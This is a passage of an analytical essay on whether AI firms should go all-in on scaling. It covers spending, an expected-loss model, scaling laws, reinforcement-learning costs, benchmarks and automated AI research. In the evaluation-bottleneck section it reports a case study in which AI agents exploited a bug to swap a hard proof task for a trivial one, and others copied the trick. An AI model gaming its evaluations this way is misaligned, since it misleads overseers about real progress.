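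These sums are poor evidence that the companies accept the five premises. Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled in a year, and Microsoft's finance chief said that demand still exceeds supply. A company in that position would build data centres even if it thought superintelligence was a fantasy. By Fitzgerald's count, Amazon and Google did not mention superintelligence when they presented their results in October.

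OpenAI is a purer case of going all-in, because it has no older business to fall back on. In February 2026 it told investors it aimed to spend around $600 billion on compute by 2030. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) reports a figure of about $856 billion from a July presentation, but that figure includes infrastructure, so the two may not cover the same things. An analyst at the research firm Bernstein added up OpenAI's disclosed contracts and got $614 billion by 2030, according to ITHome's *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*. OpenAI expects about $36 billion of revenue in 2026 and is on track to burn $45 billion in cash, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026).

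Anthropic has committed to between $542 billion and $567 billion of future computing capacity, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. That is about as much as its main competitor has committed to, even though Anthropic's chief executive is asking everyone to slow down. Anthropic's contracts run from one to 20 years, however, so the two totals are not directly comparable. Adding them to the capital expenditure of Amazon and Microsoft would count some spending twice, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent many of the data centres those companies are building.

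Chinese spending is smaller. Alibaba (2025) said it would exceed its three-year plan of 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion), but that plan is less than half of what Meta will spend in 2026 alone.

Son may be the most exposed. SoftBank had invested $32 billion in OpenAI by June 2025, and he told shareholders "I'm all in on OpenAI", according to GMT8 Press' *SoftBank sets sights on leading the Artificial Super Intelligence race*. The Next Web (2026) judged that he had staked a larger share of his balance sheet on one idea than almost any other living investor. When asked about a bubble this June, he called the idea "an insult to AI" (DealStreetAsia, *SoftBank's Son calls talk of a bubble an 'insult to AI'*, 2026), which doesn't answer the worry. Zuckerberg at least accepts that the money could be lost and says why he would risk it.

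### When overspending beats arriving late

Zuckerberg's reasoning can be written as a comparison of two mistakes. Let q be the chance that scaling produces superintelligence soon, V the loss to a company from being late if it does, and S the money the company wastes by going all-in if it doesn't. A cautious company expects to lose qV. A company that goes all-in expects to lose (1−q)S. Going all-in therefore pays when

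qV > (1−q)S, or equivalently q > S/(V+S).

Suppose V is $2 trillion and S is $200 billion. Going all-in is then the better choice if q exceeds 200/2,200, or about 9%. Someone who thinks scaling will probably fail should still go all-in if they put q above that threshold, so saying that AI is probably a bubble does not answer Zuckerberg's argument.

These values are illustrative. S is Zuckerberg's "couple of hundred billion", and nobody has measured V. Only their ratio affects the answer. If lateness cost $400 billion instead of $2 trillion, q would have to exceed a third. In Zuckerberg's own example, being late means being ready two years after superintelligence becomes possible. V is then the cost of that two-year delay, which could be much less than the whole value of superintelligence if latecomers can catch up.

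The estimate of S is also uncertain. If superintelligence arrives later than expected, some of the early investment will still be useful, and cloud customers may rent the machines in the meantime. But Alphabet says in Fitzgerald that about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure goes on servers and networking equipment that generally last six years. Servers bought three years too early would be halfway through their lifespan when they were needed, and probably obsolete.

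The calculation also assumes that a company that goes all-in will arrive in time. Let p be the chance that it does, given that scaling succeeds. If a company that loses the race has wasted its money, the condition becomes qpV > (1−qp)S. With five equally matched companies and a single winner, p is one in five, and q has to exceed 45% rather than 9%. Son's "winner takes all" makes winning more valuable but also makes each competitor more likely to lose. Wu's five or six surviving platforms would give each company a better chance, but would also reduce the loss from being a little late.

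An expected-loss calculation also counts every dollar equally, which is reasonable for Meta but less so for a company that the losses would bankrupt. If superintelligence is possible but takes two years longer than OpenAI has planned for, Meta will have had some bad quarters, while OpenAI might no longer exist to benefit. Zuckerberg made a version of this point when he said that OpenAI and Anthropic depend on their ability to keep raising money.

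#### Losses to everyone else

The calculation so far includes only one company's money. Much of V is a transfer, because the business Meta loses by being late goes to whoever arrives first. For the public, V is only the benefit of everyone having superintelligence sooner.

Outsiders can also be harmed. Let D be the harm they should expect if scaling succeeds soon, whether from lost livelihoods or from systems nobody can control, and let V now be the benefit to the public. Going all-in is then worthwhile for everyone only when q(V−D) > (1−q)S. If D is larger than V, no value of q meets this condition, and greater confidence in scaling becomes a stronger reason to hold back. Two people who agree that scaling will probably work can therefore disagree about going all-in because their estimates of D differ.

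Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute clearly thinks D is very large. After Zuckerberg published an essay on superintelligence in August 2026, Aguirre told Fortune (2026) that Meta's path was "ultimately one of human replacement and disempowerment" and asked governments to bring about a pause. The essay addressed a different danger, that a few people would control superintelligence, and proposed distributing it widely. Wide distribution might reduce the harm from concentrated power, but it would do little about a system that nobody can control.

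Outsiders also lose money if scaling fails. Stocks lost more than $5 trillion in value in the dot-com crash, as Lazarus notes, and most of the people who owned them had not made the decision to build too much.

#### The value of waiting for evidence

The formula also allows a company only two choices, while real companies can spend in stages. Suppose a company first spends $50 billion of its $200 billion, and spends the rest only if the next model does as well as scaling predicts. If q is 30%, there is a 70% chance that scaling fails and the company saves $150 billion, for an expected saving of $105 billion. In the other 30% of cases, the company arrives somewhat late. Staging is better unless that delay costs more than $350 billion, about a sixth of the $2 trillion assumed for V.

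Staging works only if the results of the first $50 billion help predict those of the next $150 billion. Under the commitment premise, they do not, so the case against staging depends heavily on whether that premise is true.

Existing contracts leave some room to change course. Bernstein's analyst points out that OpenAI's suppliers usually deliver capacity in batches, that payments begin as data centres open, and that delays and cancellations could reduce the total. Other obligations may be harder to get out of. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion in future purchase commitments, more than four times what it planned to spend on capital equipment this year.

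### Do breakthroughs need full commitment?

GPT-3 is the best example in favor of scaling. OpenAI trained eight versions in different sizes, all with the same basic design, and tested them on simple arithmetic. The largest could add two-digit numbers almost without error. The second largest, with 13 billion parameters, got about half of them right, and the smaller ones did poorly. Nobody had set out to teach any of them arithmetic. A laboratory that had stopped at a billion parameters would have had little reason to expect that larger models could do it.

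GPT-4 continued the pattern. By OpenAI's figures, it scored in about the top tenth of candidates on a simulated bar exam, where its predecessor had scored in about the bottom tenth. A later analysis by an outside researcher ranked GPT-4 considerably lower, though still well above its predecessor. OpenAI kept the model's size secret, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gain came from size.

But a developer can learn something from a partial commitment to scaling. The 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, less than a tenth the size of the full model, gave a strong hint of what the full model could do. OpenAI used training runs with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict accurately how well the finished model would predict text, and runs with at most a thousandth to predict its success rate on a set of programming problems.

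People trust scaling because its results are predictable, but that predictability also weakens the argument for going all-in, since a company can learn a lot from smaller models before it commits everything. The best reply is that specific abilities are harder to predict than average performance, and that superintelligence might depend on abilities that smaller models don't show at all. That could be true, but it would also make scaling a less certain route to superintelligence.

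The transformer, the network design behind GPT-3 and nearly every frontier model since, is strong evidence for the other side. Eight researchers, most of them at Google, published it in 2017. Earlier language networks mostly read a sentence one word at a time. A transformer compares all the words in a passage at once, so a developer can split the work across many processors. The researchers trained their largest version in three and a half days on eight chips, and it beat the best existing systems at translating English into German. Stanford University's 2024 *AI Index* estimated that the original transformer cost about $900 to train, compared with $78 million for GPT-4.

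The transformer, which made today's scaling possible, came from a small experiment at Google. The company had many other projects at the time and was not all-in on language models, let alone on superintelligence. Defenders of the commitment premise can fairly answer that the transformer looked like a better translation program until OpenAI made it enormous. Finding out how much it mattered was expensive, even though the original experiment was cheap.

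DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company released in January 2025, is a weaker counterexample than it first appears. A reasoning model writes out many intermediate steps before it answers. DeepSeek trained R1 largely by reinforcement learning, using automatic checks on mathematics and programming problems, and R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 on many tests. DeepSeek later put the cost of this training at $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for the model it started from. Neither figure includes earlier experiments or the price of the chips.

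DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI announced o1, showing that a follower with much less money could soon reproduce a breakthrough. This is better evidence against the lateness premise than against the commitment premise. If a competitor can catch up in four months, V is small, at least for this kind of advance. V might be larger if the leader's model could speed up the leader's own research, as Aschenbrenner expects.

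DeepSeek's researchers also found support for scaling when they trained a smaller model by reinforcement learning alone. It did worse than a model of the same size that had learned from R1's answers. They concluded that going beyond the current frontier might still require stronger starting models and more reinforcement learning.

The strict form of the commitment premise is therefore false, because at least one essential breakthrough cost almost nothing to find. This doesn't rule out the weaker premise that someone has to run an idea at great scale to discover what it can do. But the weaker premise doesn't imply that every company should do this, or that any company should spend everything on it.

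### Other research, and the lenders

A company that goes all-in on scaling has fewer chips for researchers with unproven ideas, and managers who have promised investors a better model have good reasons to give those researchers chips last. If the present method then stalls, the company will have gone years without looking for a replacement. Ilya Sutskever, who made the original case for big experiments in 2017, now complains that scaling has crowded out new ideas.

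Defenders reply that a new idea has to be tested at scale anyway. Many changes to a network help a small model and do nothing for a large one, so a lab with little compute can spend years on ideas that don't work at scale. Zuckerberg says that having the most compute per researcher is a strategic advantage for both research and hiring, according to TechRepublic's *Meta’s Plan is to 'Deliver Personal Superintelligence to Everyone'*. He also thinks a company spending hundreds of billions on compute should do whatever it takes to get the best 50 to 70 researchers.

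The reply is a good defence of buying a lot of compute, and some evidence supports it. The research institute Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on experiments and other development rather than on the final training of released models. But the reply leaves open which ideas should get the compute. The objection would still apply to a company that owned the largest cluster in the world but tested only small variations on the transformer.

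Borrowing is a more recent problem. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026), and Goldman Sachs expects another $400 billion of borrowing in 2027. The largest companies can probably carry this debt. Bernstein's analyst worries more about specialised computing suppliers, which rely on expensive financing and need customers to keep renting from them after the current shortage ends.

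OpenAI similarly depends on investors' moods. Denar.mk's *„OpenAI“ очекува годинава да потроши 45 милијарди долари* reported that the company is now trying to raise $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, down from an earlier target of at least $30 billion at $1.4 trillion. Anthropic warned in the prospectus for its stock-market listing that its future payments could harm its liquidity.

These obligations also make it harder to stop. A company that owes its suppliers billions every quarter needs steady revenue, which a pause on releasing new models would threaten, even if the company had found a reason to pause. A pause on training alone would be easier to afford, because the company could use the idle chips to serve existing customers or study the models it already had. Either way, fixed payments make the fifth premise harder to satisfy, because working out how to control the models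 along the way may require a company to pause while it still owes money to its lenders.

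## Whether scaling produces the missing breakthroughs

A company that goes all-in on scaling is betting that a much larger model will be much better than its current one. Its main evidence is the scaling laws, which researchers fit to small training runs and use to predict the results of larger ones. These laws have worked very well for text prediction. Nobody has an equally good law for the ability to produce scientific ideas, so most of the dispute is about how much improving text prediction also improves other abilities.

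### The Chinchilla formula

The best-known scaling law comes from DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models, the largest with about 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to the results:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens (words and word fragments) in the training text, and L is the loss. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gave that token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. No model can do that on real text, because people can finish the same sentence in many ways. The first term, 1.69, is an estimate of the loss a perfect predictor would have. The second term is the penalty for a network of limited size, and the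 third is for a limited amount of training text.

The team used its results to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. For these numbers the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so training a model ten times larger on ten times as much text takes 100 times the compute. The predicted loss then falls to 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086, or about 1.81.

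Perplexity is e (about 2.718) raised to the power of the loss. In this example, it falls from 6.9 for the smaller model to 6.1 for the larger one, which is about the difference between choosing among seven equally likely tokens and choosing among six. A perfect predictor would still have a perplexity of 5.4.

With a hundred times the compute, the larger model removes half of the smaller model's avoidable loss, ending 0.12 above the floor instead of 0.25. That looks like a very small improvement for so much compute, but small differences per token multiply over a passage. In a typical stretch of 100 tokens, the larger model gives the actual text about 200,000 times as much probability as the smaller one.

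The gains are probably uneven, too. Even a small model can guess that "States" comes after "United", so much of the remaining loss must come from tokens that depend on an obscure fact, a calculation or something many pages back. In *Will scaling work?*, Patel (2023) imagines a debate between a believer in scaling and a sceptic. The believer argues that a model can't predict the next paragraph of a book on evolution without understanding evolution. The sceptic replies that models already beat people at predicting text, so we need to know whether further gains make them more general. The sceptic is right that loss and intelligence are different things, which is also a reason to be cautious about using perplexity as a safety threshold.

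The numbers in the formula are uncertain. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from a published chart and fitted the formula again. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early and that rounding had made the published version worse. Their fit has a higher floor, 1.82, and predicts that the loss in the same example falls from 1.97 to 1.89. The original formula's prediction for the larger model, 1.81, is below that floor, so no model of any size could reach it under the revised formula. The difference is well within the margin of error, but it is a reason for caution when extrapolating the curve by another factor of a million.

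The practical advice from Hoffmann and colleagues, that parameters and training text should grow at the same rate, survived. Under an earlier scaling law, a developer with ten times the compute would have used 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the text. Chinchilla beat Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, on a wide range of tests with the same amount of training compute and a quarter of the parameters. Besiroglu and colleagues also arrive at about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio used for Chinchilla. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that this ratio stays nearly constant as compute grows because the scaling law's exponents for parameters and text are nearly equal. Developers often go far above it on purpose, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), because a small model trained on a lot of text is cheaper to run.

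### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

The formula describes an average over all text, but people who hope for breakthroughs care about particular abilities. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues drew attention to tasks on which small models did badly and larger ones suddenly did well. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of this research, notes that such jumps are hard to predict by extrapolating from smaller models. The argument for going all-in on scaling needs that kind of prediction.

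Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the jumps may come from the way researchers score the tests. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a model gets credit only if every step is right. A model that gets each step right half the time will solve about one problem in a thousand. At 80% per step it solves 11% of problems, and at 95% it solves 60%. The model's accuracy per step has improved steadily, but its final score stays near zero at first and then rises sharply.

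*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tests this explanation on two large sets of multiple-choice exam questions. It scores each answer by the probability the model gave to the right option, rather than as simply right or wrong, so a model can get partial credit. The jump still appeared once the pretraining loss fell below a certain level. Others doubt that the abilities are new. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) discusses the work of one group that attributes them to memory, knowledge of language and the model's use of examples in the prompt.

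The jumps matter even under Schaeffer's explanation. One wrong step invalidates a proof, so a mathematician using the model will see it go from useless to useful. But a developer can see the ability coming by measuring performance on the separate steps. If an ability instead appears at a threshold in the loss, developers would still get some warning, because scaling laws predict the loss. A smaller model trained on more text could also cross the same threshold. Developers still can't tell which abilities lie beyond the next threshold, which is a reason to keep experimenting with larger models but not evidence that the next one will have the ability they need.

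### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

The Chinchilla formula covers only pretraining. Since 2024, developers have also greatly increased reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, and let models reason for longer before answering. In Patel's debate, the sceptic says that nobody has shown that reinforcement learning can improve a model's underlying abilities. The believer expects it to work once a model can solve a hard problem one time in a hundred, because the training program then has a success to reward. The believer's view held up better, since within about a year OpenAI and DeepSeek had reasoning models that improved in roughly this way.

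The early gains took little compute, but later ones may take much more. In October 2025, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord worked out how much from charts OpenAI had published. On a mathematics competition called AIME, using 100 times as much compute for reasoning typically raised a model's score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much compute for reinforcement learning.

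Ord then compared this with pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the last. Other researchers had estimated that matching one of those steps would take about 1,000 times as much reasoning. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as reasoning for the same gain, so Ord concluded that matching a step would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning. The likely reason is that pretraining gives the model feedback on every token, while in reinforcement learning the model may write thousands of tokens and learn only whether the final answer was right.

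Developers could afford large increases in reinforcement learning compute at first because they started from almost nothing. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total cost of training by about 9%. Once it uses as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase makes training 5.5 times as expensive. Ord thought that xAI's Grok 4 had reached this point in July 2025 and that its competitors were not far behind. Genewein and colleagues report that the later stages of training have since begun to use as much compute as pretraining, or more. Longer reasoning doesn't solve the cost problem, because a company pays for it every time someone uses the model.

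Ord's calculation has weak points. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axis of its first charts, and much of the evidence comes from a few mathematics tests. Ord also assumes that the reinforcement learning method stays the same, but a better one could give the same gain for less compute, as Chinchilla did for pretraining. Outsiders can't easily check whether this has happened because, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out, companies have published little about how reinforcement learning scales.

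### Test results in 2025 and 2026

Overall progress did not slow in the year after Ord's analysis, whatever happened to the cost of each gain. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to its pages *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra*, the best score rose from 142 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The last increase was about 16 points a year, close to the average since 2024.

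ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 63% in September. According to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 99.9% on the same day when run with different software, which used features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in context.

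Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, rose even more. The best model solved about 5% of them in July 2025, and Astra solved 97.6% in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Epoch corrected many faulty problems in between and the set shrank from 50 problems to 43, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, but faulty problems can't explain most of a rise that large.

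These results rule out the idea that AI progress had stalled by the end of 2025. They are weaker evidence about breakthroughs, because somebody already knew how to solve the problems and a program could check the answers. Genewein and colleagues mention work that comes closer to discovery, including a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, both from OpenAI's systems. A computer can check many of the manuscripts in the form they are written. An idea for a better AI model is much harder to check, because someone may have to train a large model to find out whether it works.

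### Compute or better algorithms

Scaling explains only part of this progress. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows roughly tenfold each year. Hardware and spending account for about 55% of that growth and better algorithms for 45%, measured on a logarithmic scale because the factors multiply.

That split could easily be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates ranging from a gain of 2.5 times a year for pretraining at the largest scale to ten times a year for all of training. With the same growth in compute, algorithms would account for about two fifths to nearly two thirds of the total. Companies keep the training compute of recent models secret, which makes the range hard to narrow.

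Epoch's index can't settle the question either. Cunningham and colleagues use its data to estimate that a tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 15 points. The index has risen by about that much each year, which is consistent with effective compute growing roughly tenfold a year. But effective compute treats a better algorithm as equivalent to more chips, so this agreement doesn't show which contributed more to the rise.

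Some individual gains clearly came from better methods. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the Chinchilla recipe had the same effect as using 1.75 times as much compute for a model the size of GPT-2, and four times as much for one the size of Google's PaLM. A software change raised Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by 37 points, with no further training. Cunningham and colleagues note that better algorithms cut the time needed to train a model at GPT-2's level by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

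According to Genewein and colleagues, most of the improvement in algorithms came from many small changes, not from a few breakthroughs like the transformer. This helps the case for scaling, because a company may not need a dramatic discovery to keep making progress. But it also makes it hard to argue for going all-in on the grounds that everything depends on discoveries that only a full commitment can produce.

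Some evidence also supports the claim that new methods need large experiments. One study cited by Cunningham and colleagues found that pretraining algorithms improved by a factor of 2.5 a year at frontier scale but only 1.5 at small scale, so a company with very little compute would probably miss many of these gains.

### An automated AI researcher

The all-in argument avoids many of these objections if scaling only has to produce an automated AI researcher. Aschenbrenner and Patel's believer both make this version of the argument, in which the models need only be good enough at AI research for millions of copies to find the missing breakthroughs.

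AI companies have made progress toward automating their own research. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures. In *Research acceleration*, published the same month, OpenAI said it had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, and Help Net Security reported that more than half of the system's successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed a person to step in. OpenAI hopes to have a fully automated researcher by March 2028.

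These figures measure how much of the work AI does, not how much faster the work goes. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. Claude also helps with the work that people lead, so the real speed-up could be greater. But Anthropic has found no sustained doubling in the speed of its progress.

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists and AI researchers, ask what it would take for AI progress to feed itself. By self-sustaining acceleration, they mean that progress would keep speeding up even if nobody added more people or chips. Their condition is that three numbers multiply to more than 1:

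return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

The return to research is the percentage by which algorithms improve when research effort rises by 1%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the effect of algorithms on capability, measured on Epoch's index, at about 6.5. The effect of capability on research, which is the percentage by which one more point on the index raises research productivity, is the hardest to measure. It has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 15%, for the product of the three numbers to exceed 1.

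Cunningham and colleagues estimate from reports of how much AI helps engineers that this effect has been around 9% since coding agents came out. The product is then about 0.6. Roughly speaking, an improvement in algorithms would lead to another 0.6 times as large, which would lead to one 0.6 times as large again, until the effect died out. Together these improvements would add up to nearly two and a half times the original, so AI would still help a great deal, but developers would need to keep adding people and chips.

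This result depends heavily on the assumed inputs. The highest estimate of algorithmic progress that Cunningham and colleagues list is tenfold a year. At that rate, with nothing else changed, the return to research is about 2.1 and the product is about 1.2, which would mean that self-sustaining acceleration has already begun. But research effort may also be growing much faster than they assume, which would lower the product. In July 2026, OpenAI said that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

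The 9% is not a direct measurement either. People who use AI in technical jobs told METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, that it made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic reported about four times for its Claude Mythos Preview model. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Even if the acceleration started, it might not last. Suppose training has two parts that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that part free would halve the total cost, but AI could reduce it no further. AI is also likely to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making existing code run faster, and least with designing new kinds of network. Such an acceleration could make today's models much cheaper without leading to a successor to the transformer.

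The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that if a machine could design better machines, there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. The model shows that this doesn't follow, because automated researchers could do everything human researchers do and each new idea could still be harder to find than the last.

How much a company should spend depends heavily on whether the product is above or below 1. If it is above 1, the leader could pull away from everyone else, so arriving late would be a serious disadvantage, and people would have less time to notice mistakes. If it is below 1, the leader still depends on chips and staff, and a competitor that can afford them has a decent chance of catching up.

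### Routes to superintelligence and what could block them

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence: continued scaling, a new paradigm, groups of many AI systems, and the use of AI to improve AI. These routes could operate at the same time and reinforce each other. Defenders of scaling can point to the groups route, which requires a lot of compute but perhaps no better model. If the best AI stopped at human level, a company could still run millions of copies, which might together outperform any human organisation. It isn't clear how well this would work, because human groups benefit from members who know different things, and copies of the same model may gain less from working together.

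Seven bottlenecks could slow progress along these routes, and Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how serious each one is. The most familiar is a shortage of data. The larger model in the Chinchilla example needs 14 trillion tokens, and a model trained with a hundred times more compute would need 140 trillion. Researchers expect high-quality human text to run out later this decade. Models can get worse when developers repeatedly train them on their own raw output, but simulations, carefully selected output and reinforcement learning can supply more data. The success of reinforcement learning since 2024 suggests that the shortage will not stop progress, although Ord's figures suggest that this substitute for human text may be expensive.

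Money, energy and chips may also fail to grow fast enough, since further growth in spending depends increasingly on lenders or on much higher revenue. Scaling also faces a technical limit, because as developers spread a model over more chips, moving data between them can take longer than the calculations.

Neural networks trained in today's way may not be enough to reach human-level AGI. Genewein and colleagues see a fairly broad consensus that the current approach needs additions, such as the ability to keep learning after training ends. They think developers might be able to make these additions gradually, though some researchers expect scaling to fail and want to replace the approach.

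Research also tends to get harder as a field matures. Keeping up Moore's law, the steady growth in computing power per chip, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. This would be less of a problem if AI could do the research. A company could run 18 times as many artificial researchers at the same cost after little more than a year of the present growth in effective compute, though they would still have to wait for their experiments to finish.

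Genewein and colleagues describe a more speculative obstacle, which they call the abstraction barrier. AI that learns mainly from human writing may be unable to form concepts that people have not already formed. They think a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only pre-Newtonian science in it, would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity. That is probably true, but people did not get there just by reading either, and needed centuries of observation and experiment. If AI can do experiments too, the barrier might only slow it down.

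The evaluation problem looks more serious for the all-in argument, because more compute can make it worse. Developers need a way to tell whether a new system is better, and a system under strong pressure to score well tends to find the flaws in the test. Genewein and colleagues describe a case study in which a group of AI agents had to prove mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents objected and tried to alert the organisers, but they had no way to stop the cheating. A company that relied on automated researchers with this weakness could end up with many false breakthroughs.

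The last bottleneck is a deliberate slowdown, perhaps after a serious accident or a public backlash. Genewein and colleagues consider this plausible, but they expect competition between companies and between countries to work against it, and they call global coordination "perhaps unrealistic".

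## Proposals to build AI by a different method

Ilya Sutskever and Yann LeCun want to replace today's method because they expect it to stall before it reaches superintelligence. Yoshua Bengio fears that it will get there, so a method that satisfied Sutskever and LeCun could alarm him even more than the present one does.

### Sutskever on generalisation

In Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview from November 2025, Sutskever argues that scaling is running out. He calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He says companies loved scaling because it was a low-risk way to invest, since they knew that putting more compute and data into a larger network would produce something better. But pretraining data is finite, and he doesn't believe that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He concludes that the field is back in an age of research,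 "just with big computers".

Sutskever's main complaint is that models are much worse than people at generalising, or applying what they have learned to anything new. He compares two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. Models resemble the first, because developers train them on every programming problem they can find and then generate more. Sutskever suspects that developers also choose reinforcement learning tasks with public tests in mind, without quite meaning to. This could explain why a model that does very well on hard tests can fix a bug but introduce a second one, and then fix the second but bring back the first.

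People learn from far less data than AI models do. A child meets perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13, less than a ten-thousandth of the text used to train Chinchilla. Sutskever thinks people have a better way of learning, which machines could have too. He accepts that evolution may explain why people learn sight and movement quickly, since our ancestors needed both for hundreds of millions of years, but he argues that mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them.

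That is good evidence that a better method exists, but weaker evidence that the present one will fail. A company that can pay for ten thousand times as much practice may not need its models to learn efficiently, at least in fields with enough material to practise on.

Sutskever proposes a value function as a partial remedy for the sparse feedback in reinforcement learning. It estimates how well a task is going before the final score, much as a chess player who loses a piece knows something went wrong without finishing the game. He expects this to speed up learning but not to fix generalisation. He has ideas about that deeper problem but declined to describe them, so outsiders can't judge them.

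He predicted that the current approach would "go some distance and then peter out", and that a system able to learn as well as a person would arrive in 5 to 20 years. The test results of 2026 show no sign of a stall. The rise on ARC-AGI-3 counts particularly against his prediction, because its puzzles are supposed to be unfamiliar. But he gave no date for the stall and expected AI companies to earn "stupendous" revenue even after it, so one year of strong results doesn't refute him.

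Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised $3 billion by the time of the interview. Patel pointed out that, by public estimates, OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever answered that large companies split their compute among many projects, and that proving an idea takes much less compute than building the best product. His examples included the transformer and AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network he helped create. AlexNet took only two chips.

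In July 2026, the company gained access to Vera Rubin, Nvidia's new data-centre platform, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). Nvidia also invested $5 billion, according to Xataka's *Mientras miramos hacia OpenAI y Anthropic, la auténtica revolución de la IA*, which takes this as a sign that the research is making progress. The sign is weak, since Nvidia makes money when AI companies use more of its chips. A month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) suggested that a product was close, but no release has been confirmed, and the company has not published its architecture or training method. It may still release something before it has superintelligence. Sutskever told Patel that he had come to put more weight on releasing AI gradually, because people find powerful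 AI hard to imagine until they see it.

### LeCun on world models

Yann LeCun thinks language models learn from the wrong material. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in roughly 2 million bytes a second through the eyes, or about 10^14 bytes in total. That is as much data as all the text used to train a large language model, and a person would need hundreds of thousands of years to read that text. One objection is that most of what we see is repetitive, and that people who are blind from birth become just as intelligent without sight. LeCun replies that repetition is useful, because a system can learn how the world works only from data with patterns it can predict.

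Yann LeCun set out his alternative in 2022, in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. One network turns a video clip into a compact summary. A second network receives the summary of part of the clip and predicts the summary of the rest. Predicting a summary instead of every pixel lets the system leave out details nobody can predict, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. To act, the system predicts the results of several possible sequences of actions, chooses the sequence that should end closest to its goal, carries out the first step and plans again.

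LeCun's group at Meta tested part of this in 2025 with V-JEPA 2, a model trained on more than a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of robot recordings. The model could then plan how a robot arm should pick up and move objects in laboratories that were not in its training data. That is impressive for so little robot data, but the ability to move objects is still far from human-level intelligence.

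His predictions about language models have a mixed record. In January 2022, he said that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would not learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Later models answered such questions easily. He has also argued that errors accumulate as a model writes. If each token has a 1% chance of ruining the answer, an answer of 100 tokens has only a 37% chance of being right, and one of 1,000 tokens has almost none. The arithmetic is correct, but the argument assumes that a model cannot correct its mistakes, and reasoning models often do.

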